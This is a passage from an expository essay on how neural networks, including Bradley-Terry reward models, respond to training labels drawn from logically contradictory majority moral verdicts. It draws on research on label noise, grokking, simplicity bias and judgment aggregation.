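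When the inputs are long random lists, only two properties of the kernel matter. The first, g, is how quickly similarity grows as two different cases begin to resemble each other. It lets the learner apply what it learned from one case to another, and so find the rule. The second, s, is the extra similarity that a case has only to itself. It lets the learner change its answer to one training case while barely changing its answers to others. For a linear learner, s is zero.

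Any s above zero is enough for the learner to reproduce every coin-flip label when regularization is close to zero. How well it learns the rule depends on the balance between g and s. For squared error, Farné and colleagues derive the amount of regularization λ that gives the lowest generalization error:

λ = g × (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − s

If the formula gives a negative number, the best λ is as close to zero as possible. There are three possibilities:

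- If s is smaller than the first term, the learner needs some regularization to learn the rule as well as it can, and this makes it lose some of the coin-flip labels.
- If s equals the first term, the best λ is practically zero. The learner then memorizes every exception and learns the rule as well as any kernel learner can with this loss.
- If s is larger, the learner memorizes every exception even at its best setting, but it learns the rule less well.

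When 10% of the labels are coin flips, the term in brackets is 0.94, so the best balance has g and s nearly equal. The term rises to 1.45 at 20% and 5.3 at 50%. The more exceptions there are, the more the learner has to treat each case as unique.

Memorizing can add very little error on new cases. When 10% of the labels are coin flips and there are about 2.2 training cases for each number in the input, a learner with the ideal balance reproduces every exception and gets 20.8% of new cases wrong. With so little data, even the best possible method, designed with exact knowledge of how the labels arose, would get 20.1% wrong.

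More data reduces the error. If α is the number of training cases per input number, the generalization error when 10% of the verdicts are coin flips is roughly 0.31/√α for large α, or about 3% when α is 100. This rate holds even for learners that memorize everything. Halving the error takes four times as much data, whereas the best conceivable method needs only twice as much. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can reach the faster rate and still memorize the exceptions. With the hinge loss, another common choice, the best setting for learning the rule never quite gives perfect memorization.

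These learners use a fixed measure of similarity, but real networks learn their own. Farné and colleagues tested the effect of this difference on photographs, with cats labelled yes, dogs labelled no, and cars labelled at random. The training set had 6,144 images, of which 1,228 were cars. After fully training a network, they froze everything except its last layer and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularization. In a trained four-layer network, the amount that worked best on new cats and dogs still let the network reproduce all the car labels. In an untrained network with random features, the best amount made it get many of them wrong.

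This suggests that a network that learns its own features can avoid much of the trade-off, though Farné and colleagues caution that the experiment does not show that depth is the reason. The task was also easier than learning moral labels would be, because all the exceptions were cars, which look nothing like cats or dogs, so a network could handle them separately. The case of the man who did not help may look just like cases in which the majority's verdicts are consistent.

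### What remains after heavier corruption

A network trained on many wrong labels gives worse answers to new cases, but its hidden layers may still contain the information needed to answer correctly. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained several image classifiers on partly shuffled labels. For tasks with ten classes, about 72% of the labels were wrong in the most heavily corrupted sets that still contained some signal. Most of the networks fitted nearly all of their training labels but performed poorly on new images.

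Ketha and Ramaswamy then built a second classifier from each hidden layer:

1. They collected the layer's outputs for all training images with a given label, whether that label was right or wrong.
2. They found the main directions in which those outputs varied, and repeated this for every label.
3. They assigned a new image to the label whose directions best matched the layer's output for that image, measured by the angle between them.

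A network trained on handwritten digits with 72% of the labels wrong classified 34% of new images correctly, while this method classified over 80% correctly using the network's later layers. For a network trained on pictures of clothing, the figures were 25% and about 75%. Across eight combinations of network and dataset and four levels of partial shuffling, the method was more accurate than the network's own output for at least one layer in all but one case. Five standard types of probe reached broadly similar accuracy, so the result doesn't depend on this particular method.

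Part of the gain may come from the method itself, which pools many images for each label and so tends to cancel random errors. To check how much the network contributed, Ketha and Ramaswamy also applied the method to the raw images. It often did better on the hidden layers than on the raw images, so the network had organized the images in a useful way, even though its outputs made little use of that organization.

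They also shuffled all the labels of the digits. A probe still reached 95% on new images, but only because they gave it the correct labels after training. The network had kept the digits distinguishable but had no way to learn which name belonged to which. A similar probe might show that a network trained on moral verdicts distinguishes cases where both premises hold from cases where one fails, but that alone would not show that the network had learned the linking rule. Removing the intermediate person in the two-hop task gave stronger evidence, because it changed the network's answers.

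### Random errors and one-sided errors

In all these experiments the wrong labels were random, so nothing about a sum or a question indicated that its label was wrong, or which wrong answer it had. Contradictions between majority verdicts follow a pattern, which limits how far the results apply to them.

In List's model with three judges and equally likely responses, 9.4% of triples are contradictory. This overall rate is comparable to the 5% and 10% wrong labels on the two-hop questions, with which Du and colleagues obtained similar results. But under a "both conditions" rule, the labels of a contradictory triple are always yes, yes and no, so the contradictions all fall in cases where the rule implies that someone acted wrongly. Three judges with four possible responses each can answer in 64 ways. The majority accepts both premises in 16 of these, and rejects the conclusion in 6 of those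 16. So 37.5% of the cases where the rule implies that someone acted wrongly have a label that denies it.

The rule still gives the right label for most of those cases, but with a far smaller margin than in the two-hop task. In a large group with independent 60% support for each premise, nearly all such cases would be exceptions. The labels would contain hardly any examples in which two accepted premises lead to an accepted conclusion, so we could not expect a network to learn that part of the rule from them.

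Working out the premises is also more useful to a network in the two-hop task. The training data state each fact in five different wordings, and on average each fact is relevant to 16 training questions, fewer than one of which has a wrong answer. Whether the man had a duty to help might be relevant to only one or two other labels. A network could also judge directly from the description whether he acted wrongly, without considering his duties, and then a memorized verdict would have no intermediate step to depend on.

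Whether a network has to memorize the contradictions probably depends on the size of the panel. With three judges drawn at random, chance partly determines which cases get contradictory verdicts, since a different three might have reached consistent verdicts on the same case. The network can't learn the outcome of the draw from a description of the case, so these contradictions resemble the random errors in the experiments. In a large panel, chance matters much less, and the contradictions depend mainly on how the whole population divides over a case. A network might learn to recognize the cases that produce contradictions from their descriptions and predict "yes, yes, no" for new ones. It would then have learned a pattern in the majority's errors and would have predicted the contradictory labels even if they had been left out of training.

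## Overriding some labels to keep the verdicts consistent

A network can also apply the linking rule to the training cases themselves. It would then answer that the man who did not help acted wrongly, despite the label "no", or it would reject one of the premises despite its label. In this outcome, called settlement, the network satisfies the rule by contradicting some of the labels. The loss alone favours fitting every label, which a flexible network can do, so settlement needs a further cause, such as regularization, limited capacity, or a built-in restriction on what the network can compute.

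### Networks that correct their training labels

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, produced this outcome in arithmetic. They trained small networks on addition modulo 97, in which 90 + 10 is 3. In their main experiments, they used half of the 9,409 possible sums for training and replaced 35% of the training labels with random numbers. They tested the networks on the other half, with correct answers.

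They then varied the weight decay, a form of regularization that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Without weight decay, the network reproduced nearly all its training labels, including the wrong ones, and still answered new sums correctly. With weight decay set to 5, it reproduced only some of the wrong labels. At 15, it reproduced almost none, and its accuracy on the training labels levelled off near 65%, the share of labels that were correct. It gave the true answers to the corrupted sums, although it had only seen wrong labels for them.

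Doshi and colleagues sort networks into phases by two accuracies. With 35% of the labels corrupted, the boundaries are as follows.

| Phase | Accuracy on new sums | Accuracy on training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | at least 90% | at least 90% |
| Partial inversion | at least 90% | 70% to 90% |
| Full inversion | at least 90% | below 70% |
| Memorization | below 90% | at least 90% |
| Forgetting or confusion | below 90% | below 90% |

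"Inversion" means that a network does better on new cases than on its training labels, which is unusual. It occurs in two phases, partial settlement and complete settlement. In coexistence, a network learns the rule and also memorizes exceptions to it, while a network in the memorization phase has fitted the labels without learning the rule.

Weight decay probably favours the rule because it shrinks all weights, and training restores those that help with many sums more strongly than those that store one wrong label. More training data also favours the rule, and with enough of it some networks reached partial inversion without weight decay. But too much weight decay destroys the rule too. At a setting of 20, the network learned to add and then lost the ability as its weights shrank towards zero.

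Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, also moved these networks from coexistence to inversion. Many neurons contributed to addition, so switching off a few disrupted the memorized answers but not the rule. Very high dropout left too few neurons active to fit all the labels, even in networks that had not learned the rule. In a one-layer transformer and a three-layer network, only weight decay produced full inversion.

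Under regularization, the networks first learned the rule while still reproducing every wrong label, and only later lost the memorized answers. But in Du and colleagues' experiments, the networks learned the rule first and the wrong labels later. The result therefore also depends on when training stops, which could be before or after the network's behavior settles.

These networks overrode more than a third of their labels, but the wrong answers were spread over 97 numbers, so each wrong number made up only about 0.4% of the labels and competed little with the rule. Contradictory majority verdicts compete more strongly because they all break the rule in the same direction. In List's model with three judges and equally likely responses, the rule still fits most cases with two accepted premises, so weight decay might well favour it. In a large group where nearly all such cases are exceptions,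 weight decay would more likely strengthen the exception than remove it.

### Can the exceptions be removed afterwards?

If separate neurons stored the rule and the exceptions, developers could train a network on contradictory labels and then delete the exceptions. Doshi and colleagues found some evidence of this separation. A neuron that helps with modular addition has periodic weights, which rise and fall like a wave as the input number increases. The researchers scored each neuron by how far a single wave frequency dominated its weights, then removed neurons one at a time from a network in the coexistence phase.

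Removing the least periodic neurons first made the network lose its memorized answers, though it still added correctly. When the most periodic neurons were removed first, it kept the memorized answers but could no longer add. Weight decay and dropout had much the same effect as removing the least periodic neurons, since they left few non-periodic ones. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output during training, reduced the influence of the non-periodic neurons without eliminating them. A network can therefore give consistent answers while it still has neurons that could store exceptions.

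Liu and Lu found a much less clear division. They trained networks with a different activation function (the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output) on addition modulo 113, with up to 80% of the labels wrong. Keeping only the most periodic neurons improved accuracy on new sums, but not by much when many labels were wrong. Keeping every neuron but removing all except the strongest wave from its weights worked far better. Even with 80% of the labels wrong, the filtered network answered new sums almost perfectly. Filtering after discarding neurons gave a smaller improvement, so the discarded neurons must have carried part of the rule.

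The two results are compatible. The network that Doshi and colleagues pruned already answered nearly all new sums correctly, so pruning only had to remove the wrong answers. Liu and Lu needed to recover a rule that the wrong labels had largely hidden.

Their filter depends on knowing that the network uses waves to add. On modular multiplication, where the rule does not show up as waves in the original numbers, selecting periodic neurons brought no noticeable improvement. A more general score, based on the largest contribution each neuron could make to the output, did help. Filtering also worked less cleanly in a transformer, where recall of the wrong labels fell from 100% to 36.8% but accuracy on new sums rose only from 76.8% to 87.8%. Nobody knows what form a moral linking rule takes inside a network, so removing contradictions after training would be harder than in arithmetic.

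### Which label gives way

A corrupted sum has only one correct answer, but there are three ways to make the verdicts on the man who did not help consistent by changing a single label. The network could predict that he had no duty to help, that another duty outweighed it, or that he acted wrongly, and consistency does not favour any of these answers.

Repetition could make the network override a label. Suppose each premise appears in the training data four times, in different wordings, and the conclusion only twice. If the network must keep its probabilities coherent, the algebra that gave 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 for equally frequent labels gives each label a probability equal to twice its share of the examples, as long as this does not exceed 1. Each premise gets 0.8. The label "he did not act wrongly" gets 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for the opposite verdict, so the network overrides the label. This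 happens whenever each premise appears more than one and a half times as often as the conclusion.

If the conclusion is repeated instead, until it appears at least as often as both premises together, and the premises appear equally often, the best coherent network accepts the conclusion's label with certainty and gives each premise a probability of exactly 1/2. One premise must be rejected, but the loss on this triple does not determine which. Other triples might. For example, if the man's duty to help also explains why he owes an apology, rejecting the duty would mean changing more labels.

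The size of each majority might matter as well. Suppose that of 101 judges, 40 accept both premises, 40 only the first, 12 only the second, and 9 neither. The majorities are then 80 to 21 for the duty, 52 to 49 for the claim that nothing outweighed it, and 61 to 40 against a finding of wrongdoing. Reversing the second verdict would override a margin of only 3 votes, compared with 59 for the first and 21 for the third. Training on majority labels ignores this difference, because each label counts once whether the vote was 52 to 49 or unanimous. Developers could weight each label by its margin, but that would not help with a panel of three, where every majority in a contradiction of this kind is two to one.

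### When simplicity decides

Neural networks tend to fit their data with relatively simple functions, a tendency called simplicity bias. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) describe it as a form of compression, in which a learner picks the function that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the function and to encode the labels using its predictions. They tested this on pictures of handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks that also helped predict the labels. They used the theory to predict how much training data would make a network switch from one of these cues to another, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.976 with the actual switching points.

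This account suggests that the network will often override the label on the conclusion. Of 1,000 triples from List's model with three judges, about 250 have two accepted premises, and about 94 of those are contradictory. A network that works out the premises and then applies the rule derives every conclusion without learning anything more about the case. To keep the labelled conclusions and reject a premise instead, it would have to pick out the 94 contradictory triples. If nothing in the descriptions marks them, that takes about 235 extra bits, and the network still contradicts 94 labels. The network could instead override a premise if wrongdoing depended on some obvious feature of a case, such as whether anyone was hurt, and one of the premises was hard to judge.

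Simplicity can also work against consistency. In the same model, a network that outputs "he did not act wrongly" in every case matches 84% of the conclusion labels, while one that applies the rule to the majority's premises matches 91%. If the simpler network also matches the premise labels, its verdicts break the rule in a quarter of all triples, far more often than the rule is broken in the labels. Simplicity bias leads to settlement only if it favours a function that connects the three questions, rather than a simple answer to each.

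*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports experiments in which transformers learned from inputs that contained random errors. When a simpler function predicted the noisy data about as well as the true one, the transformers converged on the simpler function. *Trapped by simplicity* also notes that if one answer is much more common than the other, enough noise makes it best to give that answer every time. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports similar effects of noise for parity functions, whose answer depends on whether the number of ones among certain inputs is odd or even. Both studies use artificial data, but descriptions of moral cases often leave out or misstate details, which is a similar kind of noise.

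More data can change which function a network learns. Suppose some feature of the descriptions revealed which cases had contradictory verdicts, and a function using it took 2,000 more bits to describe than the rule. With the mix of verdicts above, that function would save about 0.24 bits per triple, so the savings would exceed the extra 2,000 bits after roughly 8,400 triples. The 2,000 bits are invented, but the pattern matches Marty and colleagues' finding with watermarks, where networks relied on the digits at moderate amounts of data and switched to the more complex cue when they had more. They also suggest that earlier training reduces the bits needed to describe functions that use what a network has already learned. The repair that takes the fewest bits might therefore be different for a language model trained on many discussions of duty and blame than for a network that starts from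 random weights.

The network's design also affects which solutions count as simple. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) build on evidence that the bias comes from ReLU, a common activation function. They used machine learning to find new activation functions that favour more complex solutions, and these worked better on several kinds of task, including some arithmetic ones. On image tasks, the best learned functions were almost identical to the usual ones. Two networks trained on the same moral labels could therefore resolve a contradiction differently because their neurons use different activation functions.

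### How groups repair their verdicts

Groups that vote on linked questions face the same choice openly, and judgment aggregation theory offers them several procedures. Endriss and colleagues define two traditional ones. In the premise-based procedure, the group takes a majority vote on each premise and deduces the conclusion. In the conclusion-based procedure, it votes only on the conclusion and leaves the premises open. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) notes that deciding only the conclusion may be enough in law but not for aggregation in general. It also notes that the premise-based procedure works only where the questions divide into premises and conclusions.

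Other procedures make the smallest change possible. *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* (2018) calls one of these the Slater procedure. It picks the consistent answers that differ from the majority verdicts on the fewest questions. Endriss and colleagues also define a distance-based procedure, which minimizes the total number of disagreements with the judges' individual answers.

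*A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) describes a way to count disagreements called geodesic distance. It is the number of steps needed to get from one consistent set of answers to another through the consistent sets between them. For example, a judge who drops one of two accepted premises must also drop the conclusion that depends on both. This changes two answers but counts as one step in geodesic distance.

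The table shows each procedure's answers for the three judges of the man who did not help and for the 101 judges above. The answers are in the order duty, not outweighed, acted wrongly.

| Procedure | Three judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on every question | yes, yes, no | yes, yes, no |
| Premise-based | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes |
| Conclusion-based | open, open, no | open, open, no |
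| Fewest changes to majority verdicts | three-way tie | three-way tie |
| Fewest disagreements with judges | three-way tie | yes, no, no |
| Fewest geodesic steps from judges | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes |

With 101 judges, the last two procedures give different verdicts on whether the man acted wrongly, although both use the same votes and are designed to find the smallest change. The totals are close, at 113 disagreements against 131 for the first of the two and 70 steps against 73 for the second.

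No procedure in the table is obviously right. Endriss and colleagues show that the premise-based procedure can overturn a unanimous conclusion. Suppose that ignorance, coercion and illness each excuse a man, and that each of three judges accepts a different excuse and rejects the other two. All three judges excuse him, but a majority rejects each excuse, so he is not excused under the procedure.

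People can at least argue about which procedure to use. For example, if moral questions have true answers, and judges assess each premise independently and do better than chance, a large majority will probably be right about both premises. That is a reason to deduce the conclusion from the premises even when a majority rejects it. A network might give the same answer because the premises appeared more often in its training data, or because its weight decay was 15 instead of 5. Those facts explain the answer but do not justify it. If the conclusion had appeared more often, an equally consistent network might have excused the man.

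People who revise their moral judgments to fit simple principles, which philosophers regard as good reasoning, can ask which judgments they are most confident in and why. In training, by contrast, labels that occur more often have more weight in the loss, and the network's simplicity bias favours functions that are easy for that network to learn. Frequency or ease of learning might happen to track moral importance, but this would need separate evidence. The same is true if developers leave training unchanged and use a logic solver to repair the answers later, because they still have to specify which changes it should prefer.

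### Networks that cannot represent the contradiction

When labels contradict one another, some networks must override at least one of them however long they train, because no setting of their weights can fit every label. The most important example is a network that compares acts by giving each a single score. Developers often train language models with such networks, called reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of responses. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that A is worse than B as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is an act's score. This probability is above one half exactly when A has the higher score, so the network cannot judge A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A.

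Suppose that the labels say A is worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. The scores with the lowest cross-entropy, also known as logistic loss in this setting, follow from a short calculation:

1. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the score differences r_A − r_B, r_B − r_C and r_C − r_A. They always add up to zero.
2. The loss is the sum of ln(1 + e^−d) over the three differences.
3. The curve ln(1 + e^−d) bends upwards everywhere, so for a fixed total the sum is lowest when the three differences are equal.
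4. Equal differences that add up to zero are all zero, which makes every probability 1/2.

The network therefore gives each of the three labels a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 3 ln 2, or 2.08. An equal mixture of three orderings gives each label a probability of 2/3, for a loss of 1.22. An unconstrained network can bring each probability close to 1 and the loss close to zero.

One-score networks cannot give all three labels a probability of 2/3. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) gives the formula for calculating the third Bradley-Terry probability from the other two. If A is worse than B and B is worse than C, each with probability 2/3, A must be worse than C with probability 4/5. The third label, that C is worse than A, gets only 1/5. The network's probabilities are coherent, but it can produce only a small share of the possible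 coherent combinations.

The network may also override more labels than necessary. Suppose the label "A is worse than B" appears twice, while "B is worse than C" and "C is worse than A" appear once each. The loss is lowest when the scores rank A as worst and B as least bad, with C exactly halfway between them. The three labels then have probabilities of about 0.70, 0.40 and 0.40, so the network overrides both of the labels that appear once, although overriding either one would have been enough to make the verdicts consistent.

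Other designs can represent the cycle. A network that reads both acts together can learn a separate answer for each pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces each score with a list of numbers. In the simplest case, each item is an arrow on a flat surface, and the comparison depends on the direction of the turn from one arrow to the other. Three arrows spaced a third of a turn apart form a cycle. The paper's model learned cyclic preferences with near-perfect accuracy, while the Bradley-Terry model did no better than random guessing.

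Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) combine the two designs in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. They use a theorem that splits any such pattern of preferences into a part that scores can express and a purely cyclic part. If the three labels above are equally strong, the part that scores can express is zero, so a one-score network learns nothing from them. The combined model did somewhat better than either design alone on a general test of reward models, by 1.23 percentage points in one case. That test was not about moral comparisons, and the gain does not show how often people's moral comparisons form cycles.

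Developers could also build in the rule about the man who did not help, for instance by making the network multiply its probabilities for the two premises to get the probability of the conclusion. When the labels are yes, yes and no, the loss depends only on that product and is lowest when it equals 1/2. The network can no longer confidently reproduce the contradiction, but it gives a probability of 1/2 that the man is guilty. These labels also do not determine the probability of each premise. Both could be 0.71, or one could be 0.99 and the other just above 0.5.

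Liu and Lu tested a similar built-in restriction in arithmetic. They made a network treat the two numbers in a sum alike, so it had to give 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 the same answer. It could not memorize random wrong labels that differed between the two orders, and stronger weight decay helped it ignore them and add correctly. But a large enough network memorized all the wrong labels when they were the same in both orders, because these did not violate the restriction. Likewise, a network that scores acts cannot rank them in a cycle, but if it answers other questions separately, it can still accept both premises about the man who did not help and deny that he acted wrongly.

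## Learning to predict the majority, contradictions included

In both memorization and settlement, the network treats the contradictory labels as exceptions to the linking rule and either stores or overrides them. But the labels also follow a pattern, because each one records what most judges said, and a network can learn to predict that. Given a new case like that of the man who did not help, it might correctly predict that most people would say he had a duty, that most would say nothing outweighed it, and that most would deny that he acted wrongly. In this outcome, called majority prediction, the network breaks the linking rule wherever majorities do, even in cases it never saw in training.

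The three answers are compatible as predictions of what most people think, because a majority can accept each of the two premises while a majority rejects the conclusion. They conflict only if read as verdicts on the man himself. The training labels fit both readings, so they don't determine which is right.

### Which cases produce contradictions

Suppose a network can estimate from a case's description the share of people who would accept each of the two premises, and that people's answers to the premises are independent. The share who accept the conclusion is then the product of those two shares.

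| Accept first premise | Accept second premise | Accept conclusion | Majority verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 64% | yes, yes, yes |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | yes, yes, no |
| 90% | 55% | 49.5% | yes, yes, no |

The last row shows that a contradiction can arise even when a very large majority accepts one premise. If the two shares varied evenly and independently between 0% and 100% from case to case, contradictions would arise in 9.7% of all cases, and in 39% of those where each premise has majority support. Real vote shares are unlikely to be spread so evenly, but the example shows that contradictions need not be rare.

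A network that has estimated the shares could answer the third question by checking whether their product exceeds one half. This check is hardly more complicated than the linking rule, so a bias towards simple functions would not clearly favour consistency. The network could also predict the vote on the conclusion from the description, without using the premises. That would work even when people's answers to the premises are correlated and the product gives the wrong share.

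Testing on held-out cases can also favour contradictions. In the example with evenly spread shares, a network that predicted both premises perfectly and then applied the linking rule would differ from the majority on 9.7% of the conclusions, while one that predicted every majority verdict perfectly would differ on none. Developers who chose between them by accuracy on new majority labels would pick the second, even though its verdicts contradict one another.

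### Forecasting from small panels

The majority verdicts of a small panel often don't show a contradiction that exists in the wider population. In one of List's examples, 49% of people accept both premises, 20% only the first, 20% only the second, and 11% neither. Each premise therefore has 69% support and the conclusion has 49%, so the population's majority verdicts contradict one another. A panel of three reproduces the contradiction only 12% of the time, compared with 36% for 11 judges, 58% for 101 and 74% for 1,001.

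A network trained on the verdicts of three-judge panels would probably not learn to be consistent on such cases. If a fraction p of people say yes, at least two of three randomly chosen judges say yes with probability 3p² − 2p³. This probability is 0.77 for each premise and 0.485 for the conclusion. A network that sees many cases of this kind, and cannot tell which judges sat on each panel, minimizes its loss by predicting these probabilities. Rounding them to verdicts gives yes to both premises but no to the conclusion.

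So the network would contradict itself on every such case, although only 12% of its training triples were contradictory. The most common set of labels, at 48.5%, would be yes, yes, yes. This is the discursive dilemma again, with panels in place of judges. The conclusion is a close call in this example, but the same contradiction can arise when it isn't. If each premise has 60% support and the answers are independent, the three probabilities are 0.65, 0.65 and 0.30, and again only about 12% of the training triples are contradictory.

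### Errors that a network can predict

Research on wrong labels supports the idea that networks generalize some errors and discard others. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) distinguishes random errors, which are equally likely in every example, from feature-dependent errors, which depend on the example's features. Random errors did little harm to the networks, while feature-dependent errors did more. In *Convolutional Network Fabric Pruning With Label Noise* (2022), networks fitted feature-dependent errors much more closely than random ones. Most contradictions in a large panel's verdicts are feature-dependent.

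*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports a cleaner comparison, which holds the number of wrong labels fixed and changes only their pattern. A weak supervisor labelled science questions, and a student learned from those labels. Both were linear classifiers that used a language model's internal features. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used them all, so the student could reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes.

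The student mostly learned to imitate the supervisor, errors included. It was hardly more accurate than the supervisor, and on new questions it agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until the same fraction was wrong as in the supervisor's labels, the student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on. When they added random flips to the supervisor's own labels, the student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, so it had filtered out the random errors but still learned the predictable ones.

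The third version resembles training on the verdicts of three-judge panels. Choosing the judges at random makes some verdicts differ from the population majority, which a network may still be able to predict. If the analogy holds, the network would not learn these random errors but would reproduce the population's contradictions.

Imitation was even stronger when the researchers made it trivial by adding a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's answer. A large language model trained on the supervisor's labels then closed, on average across tasks, only 0.2% of the gap between the supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers, compared with about 20% without the added sentence. Alignment researchers use the term "human simulator" for a network that learns to output what a person would say instead of the correct answer, and a network that learns to predict the majority's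 verdict simulates a crowd in the same way.

However, larger networks do not necessarily imitate their supervisors more closely. In the main experiments of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which used small language models as supervisors, the strongest students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than weaker students did.

### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, examined which kinds of error survive training on contradictory data. He trained transformers from scratch on mathematics problems with worked solutions. In the main dataset, each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. For example, the correct solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 15 and the incorrect one to 2x + 11.

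Some networks were trained on random errors, and others on errors from a single false rule for each type of problem, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. Krestnikov calls the rule-based errors coherent, meaning that they follow a consistent system. This sense of "coherent" differs from the coherence of probabilities.

A common test of such networks checks whether they give the correct solution a higher probability than a single wrong solution. This can be misleading. Suppose half the solutions in the training data are correct and the other half are split evenly among ten different errors. A network that merely reproduces these frequencies gives 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each wrong one, so the correct solution wins every comparison even though the network has no preference for correct solutions over wrong ones.

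Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that his error generator could produce. His aggregate share is

P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions)

Half of the training solutions are correct, so a network that only matches frequencies scores 50%, however many forms the errors take. A higher score means the network favours correct solutions more than their frequency alone would explain.

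With random errors, the correct solution's share was 59.0% in a network with 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The usual comparison made the preference look much larger, with the correct solution winning 87.4% of pairs. With the coherent false rules, the share was 48.8%. Shorter solutions tend to get more probability, so Krestnikov also compared only solutions of equal length, which gave a share of 49.3%. The network showed a modest preference for correct solutions over random errors, but no preference for them over solutions that followed the coherent false rules.

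A second dataset is closer to a set of majority labels, in which each moral question has only one label. It gave each problem either a correct or an incorrect solution instead of both. At 86 million parameters, the results were almost the same as for the first dataset, with 59.4% for random errors and 50.1% for coherent ones.

Frequency mattered a lot when the errors were coherent. The smallest network, with 3.5 million parameters, assigned the false solution a higher probability in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Random errors had less effect, even in large numbers. When they outnumbered correct solutions four to one, the 86-million-parameter network gave correct solutions a share of 36.1%, well above the 20% that frequency alone would produce.

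### When the network can learn which error to expect

The experiment closest to majority voting varied the pattern of errors in the dataset. About half of the solutions were again wrong, usually because a multiplication was off by some amount. In one condition, that amount was random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem selected it from a table of ten amounts, and the network could learn to read that digit. Other conditions used the sum of two or three last digits, which was harder to learn, or a sum of all the numbers, which no network learned.

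Krestnikov tested the networks on new problems and counted the same set of possible wrong solutions in every condition except the one with one false rule. The table gives the results for networks with 474 million parameters.

| How the dataset chose the error | Correct solution's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a sum that no network learned | 54.8% |
| By three last digits | 48.8% |
| By two last digits | 49.2% |
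| By one last digit | 43.4% |
| One false rule throughout | 49.9% |
| No errors in the data | 97.2% |

The errors in the second row followed an exact rule, but no network learned it, so they had the same effect as random errors. The effect depended on whether the network could predict the errors. The ordering was similar for networks with up to 3.08 billion parameters. At the largest size, the results were 56.6% for random errors and 43.7% for errors determined by one digit.

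A share below 50% could mean that the network shifted towards the wrong solutions, or that it learned the arithmetic less well and so was less confident in the correct ones. Krestnikov's saved results cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the networks in the different conditions did not train on the same problems. The correct solution still held 65.1% of the probability when compared with only the wrong solution that the last digit selected. The experiment therefore shows that learnable errors remove the preference for correct solutions, but not that networks come to prefer the errors.

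Krestnikov also withdraws the claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, that networks filter out a false system more strongly when its description is longer. That claim was based on pairwise comparisons. When he raised the number of false rules per type of problem from one to two, the correct solution's success in pairs rose from 47% to 79%, but its aggregate share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. In another test, he increased the number of constants in a false rule from 1 to 64. At 86 million parameters, the share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%, though it should have risen if the claim were true. These results are a reason not to rely on bit counts to predict whether a network will keep a contradiction, but they do not refute the compression account of Marty and colleagues, which concerns other tasks.

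The false rule with one constant is also an exception to the main finding that consistent errors persist. Although it was a single consistent rule, models of every size from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters gave the correct solution more than half of the probability. The rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this result.

The preference over random errors is also fragile. In the main dataset, it appeared only at 86 million parameters, partly because the measure is biased downwards for small networks. In the experiment with new problems, a network with an older design and 413 million parameters scored only 51.2%. The paper is a single-author preprint, almost all its evidence comes from mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

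### From wrong sums to moral majorities

The argument that a network would learn to forecast contradictory majorities has four steps:

1. In a large panel, the majority verdicts depend mainly on how the population divides over a case.
2. The description of a case contains enough information to predict that division.
3. Learning a predictable pattern lowers the loss on many labels at once.
4. Networks therefore learn the pattern and apply it to new cases, including those where it breaks the linking rule.

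The experiments with wrong labels support the last two steps. The second step is the most doubtful. Majority verdicts can contradict one another only when the judges disagree substantially, because the three majorities average at most two thirds of the judges. In the 70% and 70% example, the conclusion falls only one percentage point short of a majority, so a small error in the estimated share would reverse the forecast.

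Language models seem to estimate vote shares worst in such contested cases. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models' verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas from an online forum with those of its commenters. The models' share of "acceptable" verdicts was close to the commenters' share when commenters largely agreed, but differed by 0.3 or more on average when commenters were almost evenly split. The researchers prompted the models without training them on the forum's verdicts, so these errors do not show how well a network trained on such verdicts could do.

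The mathematical experiments also differ from majority voting in what the network can predict. In Krestnikov's datasets, the network could learn from a digit which error to expect, but it had no way to predict whether a solution would be wrong. With majority labels, it might be able to predict from the description whether the verdicts will break the rule. This should make contradictions easier to learn than Krestnikov's errors, because the network would not have to split its probability between two incompatible answers. But reading one digit is much easier than judging how a population would divide over a man's excuses, and Krestnikov's networks already had trouble with two digits.

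Another difference is that a wrong sum has a correct alternative that fits the rest of arithmetic. The verdict "He did not act wrongly" may correctly report what most people think, and other labels may support it. If the population regularly excuses people in similar situations, the same answer will appear in many training cases. Krestnikov's results on frequency suggest that such a pattern would be hard to unlearn.

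### Accurate predictions and violated principles

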